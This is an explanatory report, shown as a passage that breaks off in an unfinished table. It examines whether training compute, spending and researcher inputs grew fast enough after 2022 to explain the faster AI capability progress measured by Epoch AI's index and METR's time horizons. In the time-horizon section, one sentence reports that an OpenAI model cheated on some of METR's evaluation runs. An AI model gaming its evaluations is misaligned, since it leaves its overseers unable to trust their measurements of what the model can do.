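# Whether compute, capital spending and researcher headcount grew faster after 2022

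## The question, the units and the capability speed-up to be explained

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) use computing power, money and skilled labor to build models such as the ones behind chatbots. The computing power comes from specialized chips, thousands of which may run for months to train a single model. The money comes from investors, customers and the large cloud companies that build data centers, and the labor comes from researchers and engineers. The industry uses far more of all three today than it did in November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT and the technology reached a mass audience.

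By several measures, AI models have improved faster since about 2024 than they did before. Faster growth in the industry's inputs, such as computing power, could help explain this if the rise in growth rate came early enough and was large enough. An input that kept growing at its old rate is unlikely to explain the change, even if its total is now very large. The computing power behind the biggest models was already growing several-fold a year before ChatGPT, so a large total today doesn't show that its growth sped up.

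The answer bears on how long fast progress can last. Benjamin Todd discusses this in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, using the example of Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic produced in spring 2026 and that looked ahead of trend. If Anthropic got there with an unusually large increase in training compute, it reached those capabilities early but can't keep increasing compute at that rate. If AI had instead made Anthropic's researchers much more productive, they could build better AI, which could raise their productivity further. The same distinction applies to the 2024 speed-up. If it came from faster-growing inputs, it will end when chips, electricity or money can no longer grow so fast, but if it came from better methods, it could continue past that point.

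### Growth factors, doubling times and orders of magnitude

A quantity's growth factor is the number it is multiplied by each year, so 5x per year means five times as much after twelve months. Researchers also quote growth as a doubling time or in orders of magnitude (OOMs), where one OOM is a factor of ten. For a growth factor g, the doubling time in months is 12 × log 2 / log g, and the number of OOMs per year is the base-10 logarithm of g. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research organization Epoch AI updated on November 5, 2026, gives the growth of training compute (the total arithmetic operations used to train one model) in all three units: 5x per year, a doubling every 5.2 months, and 0.7 OOM per year.

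Orders of magnitude (OOMs) are the safest unit for comparing speeds because they add from year to year, while growth factors multiply. Two years of 5x growth make 25x, or 1.4 OOMs. Growth of 2.5x per year is 57% as fast as 5x per year, rather than half as fast, because it adds 0.4 OOMs a year compared with 0.7.

Acceleration here means a rise in g, the factor by which a quantity multiplies each year. A quantity that starts at 1 and grows at a steady 5x per year reaches 5, 25 and then 125. It adds 4 in the first year and 100 in the third, but g stays at 5. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal multiples, this growth forms a straight line because the logarithm of the quantity rises by log g every year. If g rises, the line bends upward. Record spending is therefore not evidence of acceleration, since spending that grows at a constant rate also sets a record every year.

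Changes in growth rate are easy to miss by eye on a log chart. Todd's log chart of the combined revenue of frontier AI companies (excluding Google's Gemini) looks pretty linear, yet revenue grew 3.2x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025 and at an annualized 8x in early 2026. He attributes much of this acceleration to Anthropic's growing share of the total. OpenAI had been growing at 3x to 4x per year and Anthropic at about 10x, so the total's growth rate moved toward Anthropic's. An industry total can accelerate in this way even if every company in it grows at a constant rate.

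It also matters whether a figure counts a flow, such as the chips a company buys in a year, or a stock, such as the chips it owns. Suppose a lab has doubled its purchases every year for a long time and buys 100 chips this year. It then owns 200 (100 from this year, 50 from last year, 25 from the year before, and so on). Next year its purchases jump sixfold, then return to doubling each year.

| Year | Chips bought | Growth factor | Chips owned | Growth factor |
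|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 2x | 200 | 2x |
| 2 | 600 | 6x | 800 | 4x |
| 3 | 1,200 | 2x | 2,000 | 2.5x |
| 4 | 2,400 | 2x | 4,400 | 2.2x |

By year 3, growth in chip purchases has fallen back to normal, but growth in the number of chips owned is still above normal. The number of chips owned responds less sharply than purchases do, but the response lasts longer.

### How the capability index works

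Showing that progress sped up requires a measure that stays useful for years, which single benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) don't, because models eventually solve nearly all the problems and scores stop rising. Epoch AI addresses this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one number per model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the 2025 paper behind the index, places model capabilities and benchmark difficulties on a single scale. It uses item response theory, a statistical technique from educational testing that examiners use to compare students who sat different exams.

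In Epoch AI's version each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score of the model on the benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how fast the score rises around that point. Epoch's example uses WeirdML, in which models write machine-learning code, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and gives both a difficulty of 145.4. A model that rises from 140 to 150 on the index should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, which has a shallow slope, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, which has a steep one. Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using models with scores on both old and new benchmarks to link the two ends of the scale.

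Epoch calculates its index from benchmark scores alone, without using release dates, compute or information about who built each model. This is an advantage here because an index that included compute could not be used to test whether compute explains its movements.

The size of a point is arbitrary. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, and a different choice would change the figure of eight points a year. The ratio between two slopes would stay the same, so Epoch AI calls absolute slopes meaningless and treats only relative changes in slope as informative.

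Even the ratio assumes that ten points mean the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale. In the formula, ten points always multiply a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by the same number, about 2.2 for WeirdML and about 8 for ARC-AGI, but these may not be equal gains in ability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that modeling assumptions dictate the intervals. It compares the index to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 isn't really the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. A scale with a more stretched upper end would show a sharper bend from the same models, and a compressed one might show none. The objection is fair, and it is a good reason to check whether the same bend appears in a measure with different units.

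### The break of 2024

For its first test of acceleration, Epoch AI extended the index back in time by accepting some models from before 2023 with three benchmark scores instead of the usual four. That gave 149 models, from December 2021 to December 2025. Epoch then kept only the models that beat every earlier score, which left 17 frontier points, and fitted two straight lines to them that had to meet at a breakpoint.

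The best-fitting breakpoint was April 8, 2024. The frontier rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it, a speed-up of 1.85x. The 90% interval runs from 1.3x to 3.1x for the speed-up and from March 2023 to August 2024 for the date. When Epoch resampled the data, a line with a breakpoint scored better than a single straight line in 80% to 90% of cases, depending on how heavily the test penalized the extra parameters.

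So we can be fairly confident that the break exists, but its size is uncertain. By the scores in Epoch's table, only six of the 17 record-setting models came out before the breakpoint. Some of the early scores are also very imprecise. Megatron-Turing NLG, which Microsoft and Nvidia released in January 2022, has a score of 110 with an interval from 94 to 127, which is wider than the frontier's total gain over the following two years. Epoch advises caution with scores from before 2023.

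OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models, in September 2024, a few months after the best-fit date. Developers train reasoning models to work through a problem at length before answering. Most of that training is reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's successful attempts. Longer reasoning takes more computing power each time someone uses the model.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) centered a broader test on these models, using four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon (the length of task that models can complete), an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index from the second version of WeirdML. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola that rises to infinity, and judged the curves by how well they predicted later models' results from those of earlier models.

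Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The best fit across those three used separate lines for reasoning models and the rest, with a one-off jump between them and a slope roughly two to three times as steep for the reasoning models. Several other upward-bending curves fit individual measures nearly as well, so Epoch declined to name a precise rate. The jump may also explain why the earlier study dated the break to April, before any reasoning model was out. That study fitted two lines that had to meet, which can only approximate a sudden jump by starting the steeper line too early.

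WeirdML was the exception, because a single straight line fit its data best. Epoch suggests that the benchmark's tight limits (five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools) differ from the conditions that recent reinforcement learning has targeted. But the data include only about a year of models from before the reasoning era, so a break would be hard to detect. The result is therefore weak evidence against the other measures.

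A more serious limit on the finding is that the three measures that accelerated are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers. This makes both fields well suited to reinforcement learning, and the labs have explicitly targeted them. Progress on tasks without a checkable answer may have sped up less, or not at all. The safest description of the speed-up to be explained is therefore a roughly doubled pace of progress on checkable technical work.

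The faster pace has held since. In a later fit, using data from September 1, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the frontier of reasoning models had advanced 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. The dashboard of November 2026 still gives 14. The older study put the pace before the speed-up at 8.3 points a year. The newer figure of 6 is lower at least partly because its trend starts with GPT-4 in March 2023 and so leaves out the steep climb leading up to that model. Epoch describes the advance since the 2024 break as linear, meaning that progress on this index sped up that year but has not continued to accelerate.

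"The frontier" can also hide who was moving. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, looked at each lab's best models separately and argued that the 2024 break was really an acceleration of OpenAI's models, which then dominated the frontier for a while. Anthropic's show no such break until late 2025. If that is right, growth in the industry's total inputs is an awkward explanation, and the inputs of individual labs deserve more attention. (The later speed-up at Anthropic, to around twice the pace of a year earlier according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), is a separate event.)

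### The time-horizon trend

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures their capability in units of time. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve to show how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% success rate. A model with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours, however long the model itself takes.

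METR (2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, or growth of about 3.6x per year. For models since 2023 alone, the doubling time is 131 days (interval 107 to 161), or about 7x per year, and since 2024 it is 89 days, or about 17x per year. The rate is faster for each later starting point, as expected if growth is accelerating. Epoch AI applied its two-line method to an earlier version of METR's data and found a milder acceleration of 40%, in October 2024.

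These rates depend on the choice of tasks. Under METR's older task set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. METR then enlarged and repaired the set and re-estimated the same models. Its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, and the doubling time fell to 131 days. A later correction made little difference. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which uses the data file behind METR's page, gives 129 days as of October 2026.

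This is at least roughly consistent with the ECI. When Epoch launched the index, five points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, a gain of 14 points a year means the time horizon doubles about every 130 days.

The time horizon is of little help for the most recent models. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was already past that mark in spring 2026. Metavert reports that METR's estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), written for METR in November, describes the relevant capabilities as getting harder to measure even as they improve. The 2024 bend is well within the range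 that the tasks could still measure reliably.

### Different dates, different windows

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly 6x in 2023, according to Epoch AI, and has grown by about 2.5x per year since 2024. Capability progress sped up in April 2024 by one method and in September 2024 by another. The period after 2022 is therefore different from the period when progress sped up, and an input's growth can accelerate in one but not the other. Growth in chip sales, for example, had already slowed by the time capability progress sped up.

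Chips could still explain the speed-up, but only with a lag. In the year when chip sales grew fastest, the best score on the extended index rose by less than one point, from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 126.6 for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. Some lag is expected because, as in the example of the lab, a one-year surge in purchases lifts the growth of the installed stock for some time afterward. Companies also need time to install chips and train models on them, and a gigawatt-scale data center alone takes about two years to build.

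Suppose that each order of magnitude (OOM) of training compute adds the same number of ECI points and that nothing else affects the index. A 1.85x speed-up would then require compute growth to rise from 0.7 OOMs per year (5x) to 1.3 OOMs per year (about 20x). Even a 1.3x speed-up, the bottom of Epoch's interval, would require growth of about 8x per year. If better algorithms supplied part of the earlier progress and kept improving only at their old pace, compute would have had to grow faster still.

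## How the definition of the frontier and the choice of break date change a growth rate

Published estimates of how fast training compute grew before mid-2024 range from 2.3x to more than 10x per year. Most come from versions of one Epoch AI database, so much of the spread comes from choices about which models to count and which years to cover. This makes it hard to test whether growth sped up after 2022. On the simple assumptions above, growth would have had to rise from 5x to at least 8x per year to explain the capability speed-up, and changing only the definition of the frontier can move the estimate by that much.

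### Fitting a growth rate and testing for a break

The crudest method compares two models. OpenAI used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP (arithmetic operations) to train GPT-3, released in May 2020, and about 2 × 10²⁵ to train GPT-4, released in March 2023. That is a 67-fold rise in 2.8 years, or 4.5x per year. But the GPT-4 figure is a rough outside estimate. The data table in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives it a 90% interval of 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵, which implies growth of 3.3x to 6x per year.

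A fitted line depends less on any one model. Researchers plot the logarithm of each model's compute C against its release date t and find the straight line

log₁₀ C = a + b·t

that minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances to the points. The slope b is growth in OOMs per year. An error that inflates every estimate by the same factor raises the whole line without tilting it. Errors that change over time do more harm, because they tilt the line. Individual errors can be large: Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* labels an estimate "confident" if it should be within a factor of 3 of the truth, "likely" if within 10 and "speculative" if within 30.

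Researchers usually estimate the slope's uncertainty by bootstrapping. They draw a new sample of the same size from their list of models, allowing repeats, refit the line, and do this perhaps 1,000 times. The middle 90% of the resulting slopes is the 90% interval. Shorter periods give wider intervals. For n evenly spaced models over T years, with a typical scatter of σ around the line, the standard error of the slope is about 3.5σ/(T√n). Halving the period usually halves the number of models too, which makes the standard error 2.8 times as large.

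A test for a break compares three descriptions of the same points:

- a single line, with one growth rate throughout
- two joined lines, where the growth rate changes on some date but compute doesn't jump
- two lines with a jump, where both the growth rate and the level can change

For the versions with a break, a computer tries many possible dates and keeps the one that fits best. The extra freedom nearly always improves the fit, so researchers need a penalty for it. The usual one is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), where a lower score is better:

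BIC = n ln(RSS/n) + p ln n

RSS is the sum of the squared distances from the points to the line, n is the number of points and p is the number of parameters. Joined lines need two more parameters than a single line, for the date and the change in slope. In the test that dated the capability speed-up to April 2024, Epoch AI had 17 points, so the two extra parameters added 5.7 to the BIC. The joined lines still had the better (lower) BIC, at 47.0 against 50.4. By a common rule of thumb, a difference below 2 means little, 2 to 5 is weak evidence and 5 to 10 is strong, so this difference of 3.4 is weak evidence for the joined lines.

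Even if a trend with a break fits the data clearly better than one without, that doesn't prove that something happened on the chosen date. A search for the best break date always returns a date, and *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends* (2026) shows mathematically that, given enough data, a standard break test will also report a break in many curves that bend smoothly.

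### One database, many growth rates

In May 2024 Epoch AI published an analysis of 333 notable models from 2010 onward, more than three times as many as in its previous study. A model counted as notable if it set a record on a recognized benchmark, had more than 1,000 citations, was historically important or had many users. The analysis is now dated, but it covers the periods before and after the release of ChatGPT and reports growth under several definitions.

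| Models included | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1x | 3.7x to 4.6x |
| Ten largest at release | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3x | 4.9x to 5.7x |
| Ten largest, without the AlphaGo systems | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2x | 3.6x to 4.9x |
| Ten largest, with the AlphaGo systems | 2018 to May 2024 | 3.3x | 2.8x to 4.1x |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5x | 7.4x to 12.2x |
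| Ten largest language models | Mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0x | 3.1x to 7.3x |

The top two rows cover the same years and differ only in which models they include. Many notable models are small, because a clever method can receive 1,000 citations on a modest budget. Counting only models in the running top ten by compute excludes these small models. The gap between 4.1x and 5.3x means that compute grew faster for the largest models than for the typical notable one. Part of the gap may also come from the database filling up over time, since the top ten tends to lie further above the average as a list gets longer.

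Using the top ten models rather than some other number hardly changes the growth rate. Epoch AI tried every cutoff from the top five to the top 20 and got rates between 5.15x and 5.44x per year. The rate changes much more under the rule Epoch used in 2022, which defined the largest models as those at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average log compute of models from around the same time. Applied to the 2024 data, that rule gives 3.7x per year instead of 5.3x.

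Even within the same database, the definition of the frontier can determine whether growth in training compute appears to have sped up or slowed down. Using only data from before GPT-3, Epoch found growth of 3.2x per year for notable models and 6.9x for the top ten. Adding the next four years of data raised the rate for notable models to 4.1x and lowered the rate for the top ten to 5.3x.

The case for a speed-up among notable models is weak. With two joined lines, the best break was in December 2018, when growth rose to 5.6x per year. But the BIC was 6 points worse than for a single line, and the joined lines were preferred in only 42% of resamples. A conventional significance test gave the break a p-value of about 0.01, but this overstates the evidence because the test assumes the date was fixed in advance, when the computer picked the best of many.

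### The slowdown of 2018

The evidence for a slowdown in the top ten is much stronger. Without the AlphaGo systems, two joined lines had a BIC 21 points better than a single line and also did better in every resample. The best break date was January 2018, with an interval from October 2016 to August 2019. Epoch AI estimated growth after the break at 4.2x per year.

AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's programs for playing the board game Go, used far more training compute than other models at the time, mostly to generate data by simulating games. Epoch considered them unrepresentative and left them out of its preferred estimate. A single line fitted to the full 14 years has a slope of 5.3x per year with or without them. But when the trend is split into two lines, they matter much more because they sit right beside the break. Including them raises the end of the first line, and the second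 line starts from that higher point, so it comes out flatter, at 3.3x per year.

If the lines don't have to meet, most of that effect disappears. With the AlphaGo systems included, two lines with a jump between them give growth of 4.4x per year after mid-2018. Epoch's main text gives 3.3x as the best fit for these data, but the version with a jump scores 6 points better in Epoch's own table. The lower figure therefore seems to result from forcing the lines to join, and a rate above 4x is the better estimate.

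Epoch AI later separately estimated growth of 4.2x per year for frontier models since 2018. The estimate changed little when Epoch started in 2017 or 2019, or used the top five or 15 models instead of the top ten. So the growth rate after the slowdown is more settled than the date the slowdown began.

Epoch tentatively suggests that developers before 2018 were catching up with the hardware already available. Experiments had been small, so a lab could increase compute very quickly by using more of the chips it could easily get. Beyond about 10²² FLOP, a lab needed a large dedicated cluster and better hardware, and growth slowed. The data on model sizes can't confirm this explanation.

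The slowdown makes the choice of baseline important. Growth of 5x per year after 2022 would be slower than the 6.9x of 2010 to 2020 but slightly faster than the 4.2x since 2018. The later baseline is better for a question about ChatGPT because it compares the years after 2022 with the years just before them.

### Language models catching up

The 9.5x for language models is the highest rate in the table, but comparing it with the 4x or 5x for all models doesn't show that compute growth doubled. The language series starts in June 2017, when Google researchers introduced the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Language models were then small compared with the largest AI systems, so they could grow faster than the frontier until they reached it.

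Suppose the frontier grows 5x per year and language models start at one-eighth its size. To catch up in three years, they must double relative to the frontier every year, so they grow 10x per year. Once they catch up, they can keep growing 10x per year only if the frontier speeds up.

The data for the ten largest language models fit this account. A single trend line gives growth of 10x per year, but two joined lines fit much better. They break in June 2020, just after GPT-3, and give growth of 5.0x per year from then on. A version with a jump fits almost equally well and gives 6.7x per year, so Epoch AI did not rule out a recent rate of up to 7x. Epoch's current dashboard also gives 5x per year for language models since 2020, though it uses the top five.

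The evidence for a catch-up is weaker across all notable language models. A single line has a better BIC score than either version with a break, so these data alone can't show that growth slowed in 2020. Small models, which are in this group at every date, add a lot of scatter that may obscure the change. Either way, the 9.5x figure is an average that includes the catch-up years, so it is a poor estimate of frontier growth since 2022.

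### The test of the period after 2022

Epoch AI also measured growth in the compute of notable models since February 2022, the date of its previous study. It found 4.4x per year, close to the long-run 4.1x, but with a 90% interval of 1.5x to 11.8x. In orders of magnitude per year, that interval is nearly ten times as wide as the one for the full period, because the data cover only 27 months and notable models vary so much in size.

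This result can't show an acceleration, and it can't exclude one. The interval includes the 8x per year that could explain the smallest plausible capability speed-up. It does not reach the 20x needed for the central estimate, but that is only modest evidence against so large a rise, since the test covers all notable models and not just the frontier. The test also ends in May 2024, when the capability speed-up had barely begun. (By September 2025 Epoch had raised its estimate for notable models since 2010 to 4.4x, which is still inside the original interval.)

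Epoch AI also projected forward from GPT-3 to estimate how much training compute the largest models would have used if the old growth rates had continued. At 4x to 5x per year, the projection gives 1 to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4's release date and 4 to 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the release date of Google's Gemini Ultra in December 2023. Epoch estimates that GPT-4 used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and Gemini Ultra used 5 × 10²⁵, so the largest models of 2023 were roughly in line with the existing trend. Two models are a small sample, but they were the largest with estimates, and a big acceleration at the frontier should have shown up in them.

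Gemini Ultra looked like a possible acceleration at Google, so Epoch tested Google's top models separately. Two lines with a jump between them scored 34 points better than a single line on the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), but the single line better predicted models left out of the fit. The versions with a break also gave different recent growth rates, 3.5x per year for joined lines and 5.2x for lines with a jump. Epoch kept the single line, which gives 4.9x per year.

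In the study's appendix, Epoch fitted two lines with a jump between them to the training compute of notable language models. The best break date was November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release, and growth after it was 71x per year. This result does not by itself prove that ChatGPT set off a surge in training compute.

The other figures in the same row of the table are reasons not to rely on this estimate. The 90% interval for the growth rate runs from 3.9x to 9,773x, and the interval for the break date runs from January 2018 to November 2023, which is most of the period covered. The BIC is 12 points worse than for a single line, and the version with a jump was preferred in only 35% of resamples. If the lines are required to meet at the break, the best break date moves to September 2019 and growth after it falls to 6.5x per year.

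Compute for the largest models also grew far more slowly than 71x per year. At that rate, it would have risen about 25-fold in the nine months between GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, but it rose about 2.5-fold. The last segment lasts only 18 months and can start at any level, so its slope can be very steep if a few small models happen to come early and a few large ones late.

### Why earlier studies disagreed

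The first well-known estimate, OpenAI's 2018 *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, was also the highest. It put compute growth since 2012 at roughly 10x per year, with a doubling every 3.4 months. OpenAI chose the 15 systems because they were well known, had enough published detail and "used a lot of compute for their time". The series ended with AlphaGo Zero, an outlier that also distorts Epoch's fit.

An unusually high value makes growth look fast if it ends one series and slow if it starts the next. In 2021 Alex Lyzhov extended OpenAI's list and found that GPT-3 had used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had almost three years earlier, so judging by those two models, growth seemed to have nearly stopped.

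Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, tried to reconcile the two results with a larger set of 123 models. Using only the years that OpenAI had studied, they found that compute doubled every 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's figure. Over 2012 to 2022, it doubled every 5.7 months, or grew 4.3x per year. The choice of years was therefore enough to explain the difference.

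Their tables also show how a jump between two trend lines can mislead. Compute doubled every 3.7 months from late 2012 to the end of 2017, and every 4.5 months from then until early 2022. A single line through both periods gives a doubling time of 5.7 months, longer than either, because the second line starts at about one-twentieth of the level where the first ends. A reader who saw only the two separate rates would greatly overestimate growth over the decade.

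Sevilla and colleagues preferred a different explanation, in which a separate group of very large models appeared in late 2015. The compute of ordinary models kept doubling about every six months, while that of the large ones doubled every ten months, or grew about 2.3x per year. They reported that they first picked out the large models by eye and then chose a threshold that reproduced their selection. Other thresholds gave similar rates, but the large group had fewer than 20 models in most versions, and they warned that its slower growth might be noise. If the difference was real, they suggested, possible causes included the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022, limited budgets and the difficulty of building large clusters.

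Lohn (2023), in *Scaling AI*, used Epoch's data but kept only models with at least 10% of the compute of the previous record holder. Two lines with a slowdown between them fit the data better than a single line, by 32 points of BIC. Lohn took this as a sign that diminishing returns were already making companies less willing to scale up. But his filter is very sensitive to outliers. Once AlphaGo Zero held the record, later models needed at least a tenth of its compute to be included, and most models from the next few years would have fallen short. The slowdown agrees with Epoch's, but it dates from around 2017, and compute still grew about 4x per year afterward, which is hard to reconcile with much reluctance to spend.

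Mixing figures from these studies can make growth appear to accelerate when it didn't. For example, using 2.3x per year for large models from 2016 to 2022 as the earlier rate and Epoch's current figure of 5x per year for language models since 2020 as the later rate gives a 1.9x speed-up in OOMs per year, almost exactly the size of the capability speed-up. But the two periods overlap, and the figures describe different sets of models.

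### Rules for judging a before-and-after claim

Four rules would have prevented most of these problems, and they apply equally to chips, spending and staff.

1. Fix the definition before looking at the trend, and use the same one on both sides of the break. The same goes for the size of change that will count. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used a threshold of 2x for detecting an acceleration, and when the historical data gave 1.95x, it reported that the result fell just short.
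2. Don't choose the break date by eye. Either take it from outside the data, as with the release of ChatGPT, or let a search choose it and report the interval around it.
3. Name the outliers and give the result with and without them. In its 2026 study of capabilities, Epoch AI went further and checked whether dropping any single model changed which curve predicted best.
4. Have enough data on each side for the interval around the new rate to exclude the old one. Epoch required at least ten models per segment in 2024, and some of its intervals still reached rates above 100,000x per year.

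## Compute used in the largest training runs

Training compute has a longer record than any other input. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown 5x per year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. Because this is a single rate fitted to the whole period, it could hide a change in growth after 2022. Checking for such a change requires data on individual models, and most of the leading companies now keep the necessary details secret.

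### Estimating the compute of a closed model

The simplest method needs the size of the model and the amount of text its developer trained it on. A standard language model takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word), so

C ≈ 6 × N × D

for N parameters and D tokens. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That comes to 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

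If the developer doesn't publish those numbers, researchers can count hardware instead:

C = number of chips × training time × peak speed per chip × utilization

According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, leaked data suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 can do 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, so running the chips at full speed for 95 days would make 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If utilization, the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice, was one-third, the total would be 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the figure in Epoch AI's list of the largest models. If it was one-half, the total would be 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

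For many closed models, neither kind of evidence exists, so Epoch AI infers compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve relating compute to score, using models whose compute it knows. It then uses the curve to find the compute that matches the closed model's score, and takes the median across benchmarks as its estimate. In a test on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average (90% interval 1.1 to 5). The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times the true figure.

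These inferred estimates are nearly useless for testing whether compute explains capability, because a model with better scores automatically gets a higher compute estimate. They also become too high over time. If better algorithms let a new model reach a given score with less compute, the old curve overstates how much compute the model used. Epoch declined to apply the method to Gemini 2.0 Pro for this reason, and doesn't use the method for reasoning models.

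By mid-2025, Epoch had listed 33 models that it believed were trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP. It graded only nine of the estimates as high-precision, and none of those were for models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. It gave no numerical estimate for eight models, including OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Even an exact estimate of training compute would omit some of the compute used to produce a model. Epoch AI counts pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and post-training, which refines it afterward. It excludes the compute used to generate synthetic training data with other models, which for Microsoft's phi-4 was about a quarter of the pretraining budget. Many labs also train a small model to imitate a larger one, and the usual count for the small model omits the compute used to train the larger one.

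### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

A lab can increase training compute by using more chips, running them for longer or buying faster ones. For models since 2018 that were among the ten largest when released, Epoch AI found that the number of chips grew 1.69x per year, the length of runs 1.53x and the speed of each chip 1.41x. On a logarithmic scale, more chips account for about 40% of the growth, longer runs for a third and faster chips for the rest. The three factors multiply to 3.6x, below the 4.2x that Epoch measured directly, because the missing data vary by model. Utilization may also have contributed a little, since it rose about 1.1x per year in the 22 models with an estimate.

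The 5x trend covers a slightly different group, the top five language models since 2020. In that group, Epoch AI found that run length grew 1.4x per year, so the number and speed of chips must account for the remaining 3.6x. If each chip got 1.4x faster per year, the number of chips grew about 2.5x per year.

Run length can't have much more to give. A lab that has to finish by a certain date can start early and train for longer, but then it commits to older chips and older algorithms. Epoch assumes that algorithms improve 3x per year and the computing power a dollar buys 1.35x, or 4.05x together. A run of T years then delivers effective compute proportional to

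T × 4.05^(−T)

which is highest at T = 1 / ln 4.05, or 8.6 months. Beyond that point, starting later is better than training longer. Epoch expects the trend to reach the limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If run length stopped growing and nothing else changed, growth in training compute would fall from 5x to about 3.6x per year.

Chip speed depends mainly on when Nvidia and its rivals release new generations. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, estimated in an interview with Transformer that the H100 is about three times as good as the A100. An improvement of that size can raise growth for a year or two, but the next one has to be bigger or come sooner to raise it further.

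The number of chips is the part that could have sped up after 2022, since a company with enough money can buy more of them. On the simple assumptions above, total growth would have had to rise from 5x to at least 8x per year to explain the capability speed-up. That would have required growth in the number of chips to rise from 2.5x to about 4x per year. For total growth to reach 20x, the number of chips would have had to grow about 10x per year.

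The size of the biggest data centers is a rough check on this. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3x per year. That figure combines the number of chips with their speed, so it should be compared with the 3.6x above. For total growth of 8x per year, it would have to be about 5.7x. Site capacity isn't a hard ceiling, because labs can spread a run over several sites at some loss of efficiency, but its growth shows no sign of a surge.

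### What a training run costs

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman et al., 2024) was the standard source on cost in 2024. It estimates the cost of the final training run for 45 models that were among the ten largest at release, counting chip depreciation during the run, networking and electricity. By these estimates, the cost had grown 2.4x per year since 2016 (95% interval 2.0x to 3.1x). GPT-4 was the most expensive at $40 million, although buying the hardware outright would have cost about $800 million.

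Epoch AI currently estimates that training costs grow 3.5x per year. In orders of magnitude, that is about 40% faster than the older estimate of 2.4x by Cottier and colleagues. The difference may not reflect an acceleration, because the two estimates cover different models and years. Cottier and colleagues also had to guess the production cost of Google's chips, which Google doesn't sell. Excluding those chips raises their estimate to 2.9x, which closes half the gap. Epoch's current figures are consistent with each other, since compute growth of 5x and cost growth of 3.5x mean that a dollar buys about 1.4x as much training compute each year, close to the 1.49x that Epoch measures for AI chips since 2023.

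The record for a single training run has risen more slowly than 3.5x per year. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* tracks the most expensive run in Epoch's database and finds a roughly tenfold rise since GPT-4, with data up to July 2026. That is 2x per year over the whole period, or 2.7x per year if the record dates from July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4. The database can only include runs whose cost someone has been able to estimate, so more expensive ones may be missing.

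Forecasts from 2024 were well above this. Cottier and colleagues projected that the largest run would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. They also reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected a single run to cost close to $1 billion in 2024 and up to $10 billion within the following two years.

### After GPT-4

The estimates below for GPT-4 through Claude Opus 4 come from Epoch AI's list, and the one for Grok 4 from Epoch AI's research summary.

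| Model | Developer | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 3 × 10²³ | 0.014 |
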